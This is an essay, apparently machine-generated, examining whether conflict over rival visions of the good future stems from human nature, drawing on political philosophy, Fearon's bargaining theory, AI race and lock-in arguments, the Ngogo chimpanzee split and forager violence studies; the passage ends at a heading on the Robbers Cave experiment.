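# Whether conflict over competing visions of the good future is rooted in human nature

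## The claim, its parts and the terms needed to test it

A vision of the good future is a view about what the long-run world should be like, including who or what should live in it, what its inhabitants should care about, and who should decide. Rival visions have sometimes led to fighting, and philosophers have argued for centuries over whether the cause is human nature or circumstances that people can change. Advanced AI has made the argument more pressing because it may give whoever controls it unusual power to decide these matters for everyone else.

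The popular form of the claim is roughly that human beings are made to disagree about the good, so they will fight about it, and so they will fight over AI. This combines three claims. The disagreement claim is that people naturally differ about ends, meaning the things they think worth having for their own sake. The escalation claim is that these differences naturally turn into conflict, meaning action by one side to defeat, coerce or exclude another, whether through violence, law, money or votes. The control claim is that advanced AI turns that conflict into a contest for control, meaning a struggle over who decides how to build and use a powerful AI system.

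Each of these can be true while the next is false. A butcher and a vegetarian may hold irreconcilable views about animals and live peacefully on the same street for forty years. If capable AI systems spread widely or improve slowly enough that nobody gains a lasting lead, two parties may fight every election over ends and still treat AI as one more campaign tool. A later part can also be true when an earlier one is false. Two companies with the same vision of the future may still struggle for control of AI, because each trusts itself with the technology more than it trusts its rival.

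### Madison, Hobbes and Rousseau

James Madison makes both the disagreement claim and the escalation claim in *The Federalist 10*, a November 1787 newspaper essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He defines a faction as a group of citizens, majority or minority, united by a shared passion or interest against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. He argues that a government could remove the causes of faction only by abolishing liberty, which would be worse than faction itself, or by giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests, which is impossible. In his account, people reason fallibly, so free people reach different opinions, and self-love ties those opinions to their passions. People also differ in ability, so they acquire different amounts and kinds of property, which leads them to see public questions differently.

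Madison concludes that government can control only the effects of faction. Its causes are "sown in the nature of man", but how active they are depends on circumstances. In his account, people do not need to disagree deeply about the good to come into conflict. He observes that "frivolous and fanciful distinctions" have been enough when there was no substantial cause for conflict, and that the most common and durable source of faction is the unequal distribution of property.

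His remedy bears on the control claim. He worries mainly about majority factions, since the majority can vote a minority faction down. To guard against them, he would enlarge the republic until it holds so many parties and interests that none can easily assemble a majority or act in concert. Both safeguards depend on would-be rulers needing the support of many people. A small group that could govern through AI systems, with little need of other people's votes or labour, would escape both.

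More than a century earlier the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), had found three principal causes of quarrel in human nature: competition, diffidence (his word for distrust) and glory. The first makes people attack for gain, the second for safety and the third for reputation. He starts from the premise that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in alliance with others. Everyone therefore has about the same hope of getting what they want, and two people who want a thing they cannot both enjoy become enemies. Each can foresee this, so each has a reason to strike first. Even people who would happily stay within modest bounds must expand their power, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest for its own sake.

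Very little of this depends on a disagreement about ends, since Hobbes's enemies want the same thing. He lists "a different opinion" as a provocation, but under glory, with a word and a smile, as something people take for a slight. He also finds motives for peace in human nature: the fear of death, the desire for comfort and the hope of earning it by work. But people who live under no common power lack assurance that others will not attack them. War for Hobbes is a known disposition to fight, much as foul weather is an inclination to rain over many days, and it lasts as long as nobody can be sure of the contrary. Promises alone do not provide that assurance, because he thinks nothing is easier to break than a man's word and only fear of the consequences makes a promise hold.

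The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of the Inequality of Mankind* (1755) that Hobbes had projected people as he found them in society back into the state of nature, together with "a multitude of passions which are the work of society". Rousseau's natural human lives alone, wants food, sleep and a mate, and feels an inborn reluctance to see a fellow creature suffer. If someone stronger drives him from one tree, he goes to the next. Nobody can enslave him, because he depends on nobody. Metalworking and agriculture later make people need one another and lead to property. Inequality follows, then rivalry for rank, and only then a "horrible state of war" between rich and poor. The rich end the war by proposing common laws that secure their gains.

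Neither Hobbes nor Rousseau had evidence that could decide the matter. Hobbes pointed to people who lock their doors at night, to civil wars and to secondhand reports from the Americas, but granted that a war of all against all had never prevailed over the whole world. Rousseau said he would lay the facts aside and reason hypothetically. They also agreed on more than their reputations suggest. In *Fragments of an Essay on The State of War*, from the mid-1750s, Rousseau wrote that individuals live under law while nations remain in the state of nature, and Hobbes had already compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. They disagreed on the narrower question of whether the appetite for rank, and for more than one needs, exists before property and settled society or only after. Evidence about foragers and early burials bears on this factual question.

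In *A Conflict of Visions* (1987), the American economist Thomas Sowell instead examined people's beliefs about human nature. He noticed that the same people oppose each other on one political issue after another, even where the issues have no obvious connection, and he traced this pattern to two visions of human nature. In the constrained vision, which he finds in Adam Smith and Edmund Burke, selfishness and ignorance are permanent, and good institutions make the best of them through incentives, tradition and trade-offs. In the unconstrained vision, for which William Godwin is his main example, people can become far better than they are, and bad institutions explain why they have not. Madison and Hobbes fit the constrained vision fairly well, and Rousseau fits the unconstrained one.

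Sowell uses "vision" to mean a belief about how people work, not a picture of the good future. Two people with opposing visions could therefore want the same world and still disagree about which laws would bring it about. If he is right, much of what looks like disagreement about ends is disagreement about facts. However, he draws mostly on the writings of political thinkers, so it is unclear how far ordinary voters are divided in the same way.

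### Five kinds of dispute

Hobbes's three causes correspond to disputes over resources, safety and standing. Sowell adds disputes over facts. Disputes over ends are a fifth kind, and the disagreement claim is only about these.

Real quarrels mix these causes. Suppose two groups fall out over whether to release a powerful AI model. Both may want the revenue, or each may fear what the other would do with the model. One group may resent that the other made the decision without it. They may disagree about whether the model is dangerous, which tests could in principle answer, or about whether a world full of digital minds would be good, which no test could answer. Sharing the revenue would settle the quarrel over money, guarantees could address the fear, and a say in the decision could address the resentment. If the groups were offered all of these and still fought, that would be fairly strong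 evidence of a conflict about ends. In practice they are rarely offered all of them, which is one reason such cases are hard to interpret.

### What "innate" can mean

The word "innate" runs together several ideas that need different evidence, and a trait can have one of these properties without the others.

A trait is universal if it appears in every known society. People in every society cook their food, but they learn to do it, so a trait's universality is weaker evidence of a biological basis than it seems.

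A trait is heritable to the extent that differences between people in one population are associated with genetic differences between them. Heritability does not measure how much a trait depends on genes or whether it can change. Humans have two legs because of their genes, yet the heritability of leg number is close to zero, because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions come from accidents or illness. Average height in rich countries rose by several centimetres within a few generations as diets and health improved, even though height is highly heritable there. So a finding that political attitudes are heritable would help to explain why two neighbours differ, but it would not show whether either could change or why nations fight.

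Evolution selected for a trait if it spread because ancestors who had it left more descendants. Many biological traits did not spread for this reason. Human blood is red because of haemoglobin, and nobody thinks the redness itself helped our ancestors. Selection can also favour a conditional response. Skin thickens where something rubs it, so a person with a desk job may never develop a callus. A readiness to fight outsiders might likewise be an evolved capacity that every human population shares but that stays dormant under most conditions. Madison's remark about degrees of activity fits this possibility fairly well.

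### Why sides fight when fighting costs both of them

Even if people are quarrelsome by nature, it is still puzzling that they fight rather than settle. Fighting causes losses, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on the split that a fight would produce on average. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon built a simple model to find out what could prevent such an agreement.

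Suppose A and B dispute a good worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. A then expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70, with the rest for B, leaves both better off than fighting. These splits form the bargaining range. With the good scaled to 1, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are each side's cost of fighting. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so higher costs leave more room for a deal.

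The result holds if neither side likes gambling for its own sake and if they can divide the good or compensate for it with money or concessions elsewhere. Some goods seem to resist division, though Powell (2006) argues that even these cases are really commitment problems. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational sides might still fail to agree on a division within the range. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to exaggerate both. If A and B both felt certain of victory, each would expect 90 from fighting, and no division of 100 could satisfy them both. Talking does not easily solve this, because a bluffing side would make the same claims as an honest one.

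The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it after growing stronger. In the same example, suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.95 next year. A will then expect 85 from fighting, so it will accept no deal that leaves B more than 15. B expects 30 from fighting now. A would promise B 35 next year in exchange for peace today, because the remaining 65 is better than the 50 A expects from an immediate war. But next year A will do better by breaking its word, and B can foresee this, so B fights now unless A can bind itself to the promise.

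This version assumes that the two settle the prize only once. In Fearon's own model they divide the good again in every period, so A can also try to keep the peace by giving B a large share today. To see whether that is enough, suppose the good yields 100 every year, both sides value each year's gains at nine-tenths of the previous year's, and the winner of a war keeps the good for ever. The whole stream is then worth 1,000. B expects 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 from war at once. If B waits, A will concede no more next year than B could get by fighting then, which is 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40, or 36 in today's terms. Even if A hands over the entire first year's 100, B ends up with only 136, so it fights, even though a fixed split of 60 to 40 in every year would be worth 600 to A and 400 to B, against 590 and 390 from war.

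The bargain fails because the change is too fast. If A instead climbs to the same 0.95 in seven yearly steps of 0.05, war in the first year is still worth 390 to B, but waiting now leaves B with a position worth 340 next year, or 306 today. A can cover the difference of 84 out of the first year's 100. Similar payments work at every later step, so A reaches the same dominance without either side having a reason to fight.

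In this model B attacks because it fears the peace that a stronger A would impose, not because it expects A to attack. Neither side hides anything, misjudges the other or hates it, and both may have the same view of what a good world would be. The model is therefore a serious alternative to the escalation claim, and it does not need to assume aggressive instincts or clashing values.

Fearon's historical examples are suggestive but not conclusive. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger, but Fearon thinks this made war more likely only in combination with other causes. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more. The islands were themselves a source of future power, so even a limited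 concession would have changed the next round of bargaining. Erik Gartzke raises a more serious problem in *War Is in the Error Term*, his 1999 reply to Fearon. He regards Fearon's conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient, and he likens explaining why a particular dispute ended in war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Sudden gains from AI, and lock-in

AI could resemble the Finnish islands, because an advanced system is a prize that also helps its owner win the next one. It could also resemble the jump to 0.95. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of improvements in AI, could give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals, and notes that states fearing such an advantage have historically resorted to preventive war. But the paper also says that policymakers with no concrete experience of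 superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and a government does not start a war over a shift in power that it does not believe will happen.

In the example with a single settlement, doubt about whether A's jump will happen can keep B from going to war. Without the jump, A and B will split the good 60 to 40, and with it B gets 15. War would give B 30, so B prefers to wait as long as it puts the chance of the jump below 40 per cent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries after an AI breakthrough, reaches a similar view by a different argument. Such a promise looks hard to make believable to adversaries who are very confident both that the breakthrough is coming and that America would exploit it. Where they remain unsure, more modest reassurances may keep them from fighting. How much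 an adversary fears losing also depends on what race models call enmity, the degree to which a competitor finds a rival's safe victory worse than its own.

Fearon's model also assumes that the winner keeps the prize for ever, whereas victors usually lose what they won to heirs, rebels or the next war. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as one group's rule or values, that becomes very hard to ever reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats it as a strict form of path dependency, in which a past choice makes the alternatives impossible to reach, not just harder to reach. Rousseau gave a similar account of the first laws, which he said turned a clever usurpation into a permanent right.

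*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could make lock-in far more durable. Constitutions and scriptures already help institutions last for centuries, because people can store and copy the texts unchanged. New technology might let a regime shape the preferences of later generations, and a world government with no outside competitors might keep its founding constitution for an extremely long time. If people believe this, the stakes of any contest for control grow, because the loser also loses the chance to compete later. But the paper also suggests that advanced AI might let people make strongly binding and very long-lasting commitments, which A cannot do in the example. The same technology could therefore give people more reason to fight for control and also make a settlement possible, and much would depend on which effect came first.

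### Four questions for each case

A case can support the disagreement claim, the escalation claim or the control claim only through the answers to some fairly plain questions.

1. What did the sides fight over? The declared reasons are a poor guide, because a party that wants money or power has every incentive to talk about principle.
2. Did they differ about ends before they fought? If the difference appeared only after the quarrel had begun, it did not cause the quarrel, although it may have prolonged it.
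3. What made settlement fail, or succeed? Peaceful cases count for as much as violent ones here. Human nature was present in both, so it cannot by itself explain why they ended differently.
4. What else could explain the outcome? Ambition, fear of a stronger rival, a bluff that went wrong and a badly designed institution can each produce a fight between people who agree about the good.

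## Chimpanzees, foragers and the age of war

Chimpanzees have no creeds, parties or plans for the long-run future, so disagreement about ends cannot explain why they kill one another in groups. Researchers can therefore use chimpanzees to examine group violence separately from the disagreement claim. Human foragers do hold views about how people should live. Ancient graves and ethnographers' accounts of more recent foragers are the best evidence on whether people fought in groups before farming, property and states. Researchers still disagree about that question, even with data that Hobbes and Rousseau lacked when they argued over it.

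### The split at Ngogo

Researchers have followed the Ngogo chimpanzees in Uganda's Kibale National Park since 1995. With about 200 members, theirs was the largest known chimpanzee community. In April 2026, Sandel, He and colleagues reported in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* that the community had split permanently in two and that one half had begun killing members of the other.

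For the first two decades of the study this was one community. Its members split into small parties that formed and dissolved during the day, as chimpanzees do everywhere. Over a year these parties sorted into two to four loose clusters. A Western and a Central cluster persisted, but their members mixed. According to Sciency Thoughts' *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026), a detailed summary of the paper, 29 per cent of the animals changed cluster each year. Among infants born between 2004 and 2014 whose parentage the team could test, 44 per cent had parents from different clusters. Males from both clusters hunted together and patrolled together against outsiders.

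These findings rest on decades of record-keeping. An observer followed one adult male for an hour, recording which chimpanzees were within about 100 metres of him and which groomed with him. Every ten minutes, the observer also noted which were within 5 metres and which were within 2 metres. After the hour, the observer moved on to another male. *Learning to Fuse Temporal Proximity Networks* (He, Sandel and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 years of such records on 219 individuals, 77 of them adult males whom observers followed directly.

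Grooming plainly indicates a closer tie than sitting 80 metres apart, but it is not obvious how much closer. He and colleagues sort the records into ten types of contact, build a separate network for each type in each year, and add the ten together:

*A*(*t*) = *W*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + … + *W*<sub>10</sub>*A*<sub>10</sub>(*t*), where 0 < *W*<sub>1</sub> ≤ … ≤ *W*<sub>10</sub>

*A*(*t*) gives the strength of the tie between every pair of animals in year *t*. Closer contact never gets a lower weight, and an algorithm looks for the weights that make the pattern of ties change least from one year to the next. This should, if anything, make a sudden rupture look smaller than it was. Observers followed only males, so they know much less about what the females did as the community split, and the method cannot correct for that.

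On 24 June 2015 Aaron Sandel, the lead author, was watching a Western party when it heard Central chimpanzees nearby. Normally the two parties would have met noisily and mingled. This time the Western chimpanzees fell silent, touched one another for reassurance and ran, and the Central ones chased them. The clusters then avoided each other for six weeks, which nobody had seen before. No infant conceived after March of that year had parents from both clusters. Western males first patrolled against the Central cluster in 2016, when two Central males were still among them, and Central males began their own patrols in 2017. By then the middle of the old territory had become a border. The separation was complete by 2018, when the Western group had 83 members and the Central group 107, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*.

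The killing began the same year. From 2018 to 2024 the team recorded 24 lethal attacks by Western chimpanzees, seven on adult males and 17 on infants. They saw 20 of these and inferred the other four. Another 14 adolescent and adult males disappeared from the Central group in those years without showing signs of illness, so the real toll may be much higher. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* mentions at least two more attacks on Central males since the study's data end. Errol, the first to die, was a young male whom Sandel had watched grow up. Nicioli (2026), in *Chimpanzees in Uganda are in a ‘civil war’*, reports that five Western males attacked Errol after feeding at a fig tree near the middle of the old territory. In 2019 the Western group killed a male who had associated with his attackers before the split.

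The attackers came from the smaller Western group, which had 10 males over the age of 12 in 2018, compared with 30 in the Central group. Sandel thinks cohesion gave them their advantage. Three males at the core of the Western group had stuck together for years, even when they shared a cluster with future enemies.

Sandel and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the split. The community may have been too large for the males to keep up good relations with everyone. Food was abundant but may have run short at some times of year, and males competed for mates. Five adult males and a female died in 2014, perhaps of disease. Zimmer (2026) reports Sandel's speculation that some of the dead males had been "social bridges" between cliques. The alpha male lost his position in 2015, just before the break. In January 2017 a respiratory epidemic killed 25 chimpanzees, including one of the last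 Western males who still had ties to the Central cluster. But Western males had begun patrolling against that cluster the year before, so the epidemic can only have hastened the split. Ngogo's victories over its neighbours may also have played a part, since a community with less to fear from outsiders has less need to hold together. Nobody can say which of these causes mattered from the history of a single community.

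Journalists called this a civil war, and Sandel has at times used the phrase too, but he told UT Austin that he "would caution against anyone calling this a civil war". His caution seems right, because the sides in a civil war usually fight over who will govern a state, and neither group at Ngogo is trying to rule the other. *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (Dunn, 2026) reports that John Mitani, a co-author who helped found the project, has doubts about the popular comparison with human conflict.

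Even so, former companions killed one another with no creed to divide them. They had groomed and patrolled together for years, so they did not mistake each other for strangers. Brooks (2026) writes in *Civil war among wild chimpanzees*, a commentary published with the study, that groups "exist in the minds of their members". At Ngogo, the same animals changed their sense of who belonged.

Sandel goes further and suggests that religion, ethnicity and ideology may be secondary in human wars too, and that broken personal relationships may matter more. But the fact that chimpanzees can fight without religion or ideology is not evidence that these are minor causes of human wars. Human wars also differ from the fighting at Ngogo because most soldiers have never met the people they are fighting and have no friendship with them to lose.

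### How much two cases can prove

Only one earlier split of this kind is on record. In the 1970s the primatologist Jane Goodall and her colleagues watched a chimpanzee community at Gombe in Tanzania divide in two. Over about four years, males from one group killed all six adult males and one adult female of the other. The lead-up to the split also resembled Ngogo's, with a clustering of social ties, more competition for mates, new alpha males and the deaths of males who had linked the two sides, according to Scientific American. But researchers at Gombe had been handing out bananas, which drew the animals together and gave them something to fight over, and nobody observed the community continuously. The new case carries more weight mainly because nobody ever fed the Ngogo chimpanzees.

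Two cases can show that a chimpanzee community can split, but they help very little in finding the cause. In every community that scientists have studied for long, alpha males lose their rank and well-connected animals die, yet nearly all of these communities have stayed whole. To isolate a cause, researchers would have to compare the two splits with the many occasions when the same strains did not lead to one. They are unlikely to see many more splits. Genetic evidence suggests that a community divides about once in 500 years, so even field teams watching twenty communities at once could expect only one split every 25 years.

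### Killing between neighbouring communities

Chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring communities far more often than their own communities split. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) pooled five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees: 58 observed, 41 inferred and 53 only suspected. Two-thirds of the victims belonged to a different community from their attackers. Males made up 92 per cent of the attackers and 73 per cent of the victims, and attackers typically outnumbered their victim eight to one.

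Critics of the Gombe research had long suspected that human interference caused the killings. Wilson's team tested this and found no relation between the rate of killing and feeding or other human disturbance. There were many killings at Ngogo, which people had disturbed relatively little, and none at Bossou in Guinea, which they had disturbed heavily. Later reports cover a wider range of habitats. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* (Martínez-Íñigo, Baas and colleagues, 2021) describes killings in Gabon, and *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* (Drummond-Clarke, Fryns and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in the open, dry country of western Tanzania.

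The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson, the most persistent critic of this work, replies that the deaths in the total are unevenly spread. By his count, more than half of the well-supported killings of adults and adolescents come from two episodes, the split at Gombe and an earlier series of attacks at Ngogo. He takes this as a sign that chimpanzees kill in unusual circumstances, which he still attributes largely to people. He is right about the unevenness, which counts against a constant urge to kill but is consistent with a capacity that becomes active only when conditions favour it.

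Those earlier attacks also bear on whether evolution could have selected for such a capacity. Mitani and colleagues reported in 2010 that Ngogo males had killed many of their neighbours over a decade and that the community then enlarged its territory by about a fifth. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that the females then had more food and gave birth more often, and that more of their infants survived, perhaps partly because fewer hostile neighbours remained to kill them. This is what we would expect if natural selection had favoured killing neighbours. But the evidence comes from one expansion by one very large community, which within a decade was splitting into hostile groups.

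Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing among them. Researchers have observed bonobos for much less time, but that alone could not explain the difference. Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck (2023) described members of neighbouring bonobo communities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo grooming each other and sharing food. Male bonobos are still aggressive. Maud Mouginot and colleagues (2024) found that those at one site attacked other males nearly three times as often as male chimpanzees at Gombe did. But male bonobos fight one against one and seldom form the male coalitions that make killing safe for the attackers.

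The human lineage split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos about six million years ago, before those two species split from each other. The common ancestor of all three may have behaved like chimpanzees, like bonobos or like neither, so ape behaviour alone cannot show what humans inherited. Brooks makes a similar point in Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*, citing bonobos as a reason to doubt that biology determines group conflict.

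### Early graves

The oldest good evidence of repeated human violence comes from Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in the Nile valley in Sudan that is at least 13,400 years old. Archaeologists excavated it in the 1960s and thought it held the victims of a single massacre or battle. Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues (2021) re-examined the 61 skeletons under microscopes and found more than a hundred injuries that earlier researchers had missed. Forty-one people had at least one injury, mostly from arrows, spears or close combat, and 16 had both healed and unhealed wounds, which means they had survived one attack and later suffered another. The team concluded that the community had endured repeated raids and ambushes over years, possibly because a harsher climate had crowded people into the habitable parts of the valley.

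Nataruk, a site near Lake Turkana in Kenya, is around 10,000 years old and harder to interpret. Marta Mirazón Lahr and colleagues (2016) found the remains of at least 27 people there, including 12 fairly complete skeletons, ten of which had injuries that the team judged fatal. One man had an obsidian blade lodged in his skull. The team argued that one band of foragers had massacred another and left the bodies where they fell. Christopher Stojanowski and colleagues replied that year that soil pressure could have crushed several of the skulls after death, and that the bodies' positions suggested separate burials, perhaps at different times. Mirazón Lahr's team stood by its interpretation. The embedded blade is strong evidence that someone attacked that man. Whether a whole band died on one day depends on how the bodies came to rest, which is still disputed.

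Such places are rare. Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli (2013) surveyed published reports on more than 2,900 skeletons from over 400 sites older than 10,000 years. Excluding Jebel Sahaba, they found four skeletons with signs of violence. But many killings leave no mark on bone. George Milner estimated from the records of nineteenth-century US Army surgeons that only about one in three arrow wounds involved bone. The true number of victims could therefore be several times what a survey of skeletons finds, though tripling the four would still give a very small share of 2,900.

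### Why the counts disagree

The economist Samuel Bowles (2009) estimated what fraction of deaths among foragers came from war. The average was about 14 per cent both across 15 archaeological sites and across eight societies described by ethnographers. In his model, mortality on that scale could let altruism spread by natural selection, even though a person who risks death for the group leaves fewer children than a shirker in the same group. The trait can spread if groups with more altruists win more wars and take the losers' land. Altruism toward insiders and hostility toward outsiders would then have evolved together.

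Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) collected all 148 lethal events in the most reliable early accounts of 21 mobile forager societies. In more than half, one person killed one other person. Most of the events arose from personal quarrels, family disputes, accidents or the execution of offenders. Nearly half of the events came from one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most killing among mobile foragers was homicide, with some feuding, and that little of it was war.

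José María Gómez and colleagues (2016) gathered causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and 600 human populations, then used humans' place in the mammal family tree to predict what share of human deaths other humans would cause. Across mammals, members of the same species cause about 0.3 per cent of deaths. The prediction for humans was 2 per cent, close to what the team found in the earliest human remains. The human figure rose far above 2 per cent in some later periods and has fallen far below it in many modern states.

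Much of the gap between 14 per cent and 2 per cent comes from counting different things. Gómez's team counted every killing within a species, including infanticide, which is common in many primates and has nothing to do with war. Bowles aimed to count only deaths in war but drew on sites and societies where someone had already studied violence. Ferguson reviewed the archaeological cases and objected that some of the sites had only one violent death, which might have been a murder. Fry and Söderberg's raw counts leave out how many people lived in each society and how long each was observed, so they show what kinds of killing took place but not the rate.

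Some of the dispute is about how to define war. If a man kills his neighbour and the dead man's brothers ambush the killer's cousin a year later, Fry would call this a feud, because the brothers have a grievance against a particular family. A researcher who defines war as any killing by a coalition from another group could count the same ambush as war. Nobody can tell whether the killings at Jebel Sahaba were part of a feud or a war in Fry's sense.

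Contact with states further complicates the ethnographic record. Nearly everything anthropologists know about living foragers comes from people whom colonists had already displaced, armed, infected or policed. Ferguson argues that contact often set off wars that outsiders then mistook for ancient custom. In two societies in Bowles's sample, the Ache of Paraguay and the Hiwi of Venezuela and Colombia, settlers rather than other foragers had done much of the killing. But colonial police also suppressed fighting, so a later ethnographer could find peace where there had been raids a generation earlier. The political scientist Azar Gat therefore gives special weight to Australia, a continent of foragers with no states and almost no farming until the British arrived in 1788. Early accounts from there describe raids, ambushes and pitched battles between Aboriginal groups. These accounts are probably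 the best evidence that war does not require states, though Australian groups were often larger and more tied to a territory than the small mobile bands on which Fry bases his argument.

### The case for deep roots and the case against

The primatologist Richard Wrangham has made the most developed argument that human war has evolutionary roots. Under his imbalance-of-power hypothesis, natural selection favours killing rivals when the risk to the killers is low. Chimpanzees forage in parties of changing size, so a group of males on patrol sometimes meets a neighbour alone. Eight attackers can kill one victim with almost no injury to themselves, and each dead rival makes the next border dispute easier to win. The Ngogo attacks fit this hypothesis even though the Western group was smaller overall, because its males attacked in parties and the hypothesis concerns the balance of numbers at the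 encounter.

In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) Wrangham tries to explain why people are so much calmer than chimpanzees in daily life yet so capable of massacre. He separates reactive aggression, an impulsive response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned and serves a goal. He argues that humans have little reactive aggression and a great deal of proactive aggression. He thinks people domesticated themselves. Once they had language, weaker men could conspire to kill a bully, and over perhaps 300,000 years these executions removed the most hot-tempered men from the population, much as Soviet breeders produced tame foxes by letting only the calmest ones reproduce. The ability to plan a killing together survived, and raiding parties also use it.

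Several steps in this argument are weak. Anthropologists have recorded executions of bullies in many small societies, but nobody knows how common they were 200,000 years ago. Biologists also dispute whether domesticated animals share the set of physical traits that Wrangham looks for in human fossils, and the foxes in the famous domestication experiment descended from animals that Canadian fur farms had already been breeding for decades. Still, his account does not make war inevitable, because if coalitions kill when the risk to themselves is low, anything that raises that risk should reduce the killing.

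Fry's best argument rests on how mobile foragers live. Bands are small and their membership keeps changing, so almost everyone has relatives in neighbouring bands. There is little stored wealth to steal, no leader can order anyone to fight, and people who quarrel can move away. Under those conditions killings happen, sometimes often, but groups have little reason or means to wage organised war. On this view, war spread as people settled, stored food and acquired chiefs, mostly within the last ten thousand years or so. Fry also studies peace systems, which are clusters of neighbouring societies that do not make war on each other, such as the peoples of the Upper Xingu in Brazil. He and his colleagues (2021) compared 16 peace systems with 30 other societies and found that the peace systems had more shared identity, more interdependence, and stronger norms and rituals of peace. The comparison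 does not show which causes which, because peace may produce some of these features as well as depend on them.

Twenty scientists wrote this side's manifesto, the Seville Statement on Violence, in May 1986, and UNESCO adopted it in 1989. The statement rejects five claims as "scientifically incorrect": that humans inherited a tendency to make war from animal ancestors, that war is genetically programmed, that evolution selected for aggression more than for other behaviour, that humans have a "violent brain", and that instinct or any single motive causes war.

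Forty years later, some parts of the Statement hold up better than others. Hardly any serious researcher argues that war is genetically programmed or has a single motive, and Wrangham does not. But the Statement supported its first proposition by saying that scientists had reported only a few cases of destructive fighting between organised groups in wild species. That was fair in 1986 but is no longer true, given the 152 killings Wilson reported and what has happened at Ngogo since. The Statement also failed to distinguish a tendency from a necessity. Humans might have inherited a readiness for group violence under certain conditions without being condemned to use it. Much of the evidence now favours that position, but the Statement leaves little room for it.

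### How peace between groups could evolve

In *The Evolution of Peace* (2024), the anthropologist Luke Glowacki asks why human groups so often trade, intermarry and leave each other alone if attacking neighbours can benefit the attackers. His fieldwork among the Nyangatom, herders on the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan, suggests one reason peace is hard to keep. Young men there raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. Glowacki and Wrangham (2015) found that men who had taken part in more raids went on to have more wives and children, since a man needs cattle to marry. The raider keeps much of the gain while the whole group bears the risk of revenge, so raids can continue even when the community wants peace.

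An example with invented payoffs shows how this works. Two groups each choose whether to keep the peace or raid. If both keep the peace, they trade and each gets 5. If only one raids, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. If both raid, each gets 1. Each group therefore does best by matching what its neighbour does. If *q* is the chance that the neighbour keeps the peace, a peaceful group expects 5*q* and a raiding group expects 4*q* + (1 − *q*), so keeping the peace is better only when *q* is above one half.

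Now suppose the neighbours sincerely want peace but have 50 young men, each with a 2 per cent chance of going raiding on his own initiative this year. The chance that none of them does is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36 per cent, which is too low to make peace the better choice. If elders can fine or shame raiders until each man's chance falls to 0.5 per cent, the chance of no raids rises to about 78 per cent, and peace becomes the better choice for both sides. This resembles Fearon's commitment problem, except that here a group cannot make a believable promise because it cannot control its own members.

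Glowacki therefore argues that lasting peace needs norms against unauthorised raiding, people with the standing to enforce them, and ways to settle grievances, such as compensation for a death. He thinks some cooperation between human groups goes back at least 300,000 years, but that these preconditions appeared only within the last 100,000 years and existed alongside intermittent violence. He also points out that the same institutions make larger wars possible, because a society that can stop its young men from raiding can also send them to war together.

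The dates are the weakest part of the account. Stone tools found far from their source suggest exchange between groups, but people may simply have walked a long way, and norms do not fossilise. Bonobos also pose a problem for the account, since they get along with neighbouring groups without elders or fines. Glowacki answers that human groups depend on each other for goods and help over generations, which goes well beyond tolerating another group at a fruit tree.

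### Capacity and motive

The evidence suggests that humans evolved a capacity for group violence rather than a constant drive toward it. Chimpanzees, our close relatives, kill in coalitions without any ideology, and humans were attacking one another repeatedly more than 13,000 years ago. Yet recorded killing ranges from almost none to a great deal among forager societies with much the same biology, and within single societies over time. Differences that large must come mostly from circumstances. This gives the escalation claim some support, but only in that people who have come to see each other as enemies do not need to learn from scratch how to attack in groups.

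This evidence gives the disagreement claim almost no support. An arrowhead in a hip bone looks the same whether the archer wanted a fishing ground, revenge for a brother or an end to his neighbours' offensive rites. The motives ethnographers recorded were commonly revenge, jealousy and quarrels over women, but outsiders wrote these down, often long after the event and through interpreters. Even a complete list of foragers' motives would not settle the matter. A band of thirty people could kill its neighbours or drive them off, but it could not decide how strangers a thousand miles away would live or what their great-grandchildren would believe. People may have rarely fought over such things because nobody could control them.

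## Experiments on how strangers form rival groups

When two hostile groups disagree about how people should live, historians often cannot tell whether the hostility or the disagreement came first. Psychologists have tried to find out by dividing people who barely differ into groups and watching whether hostility develops.

### The Robbers Cave camp

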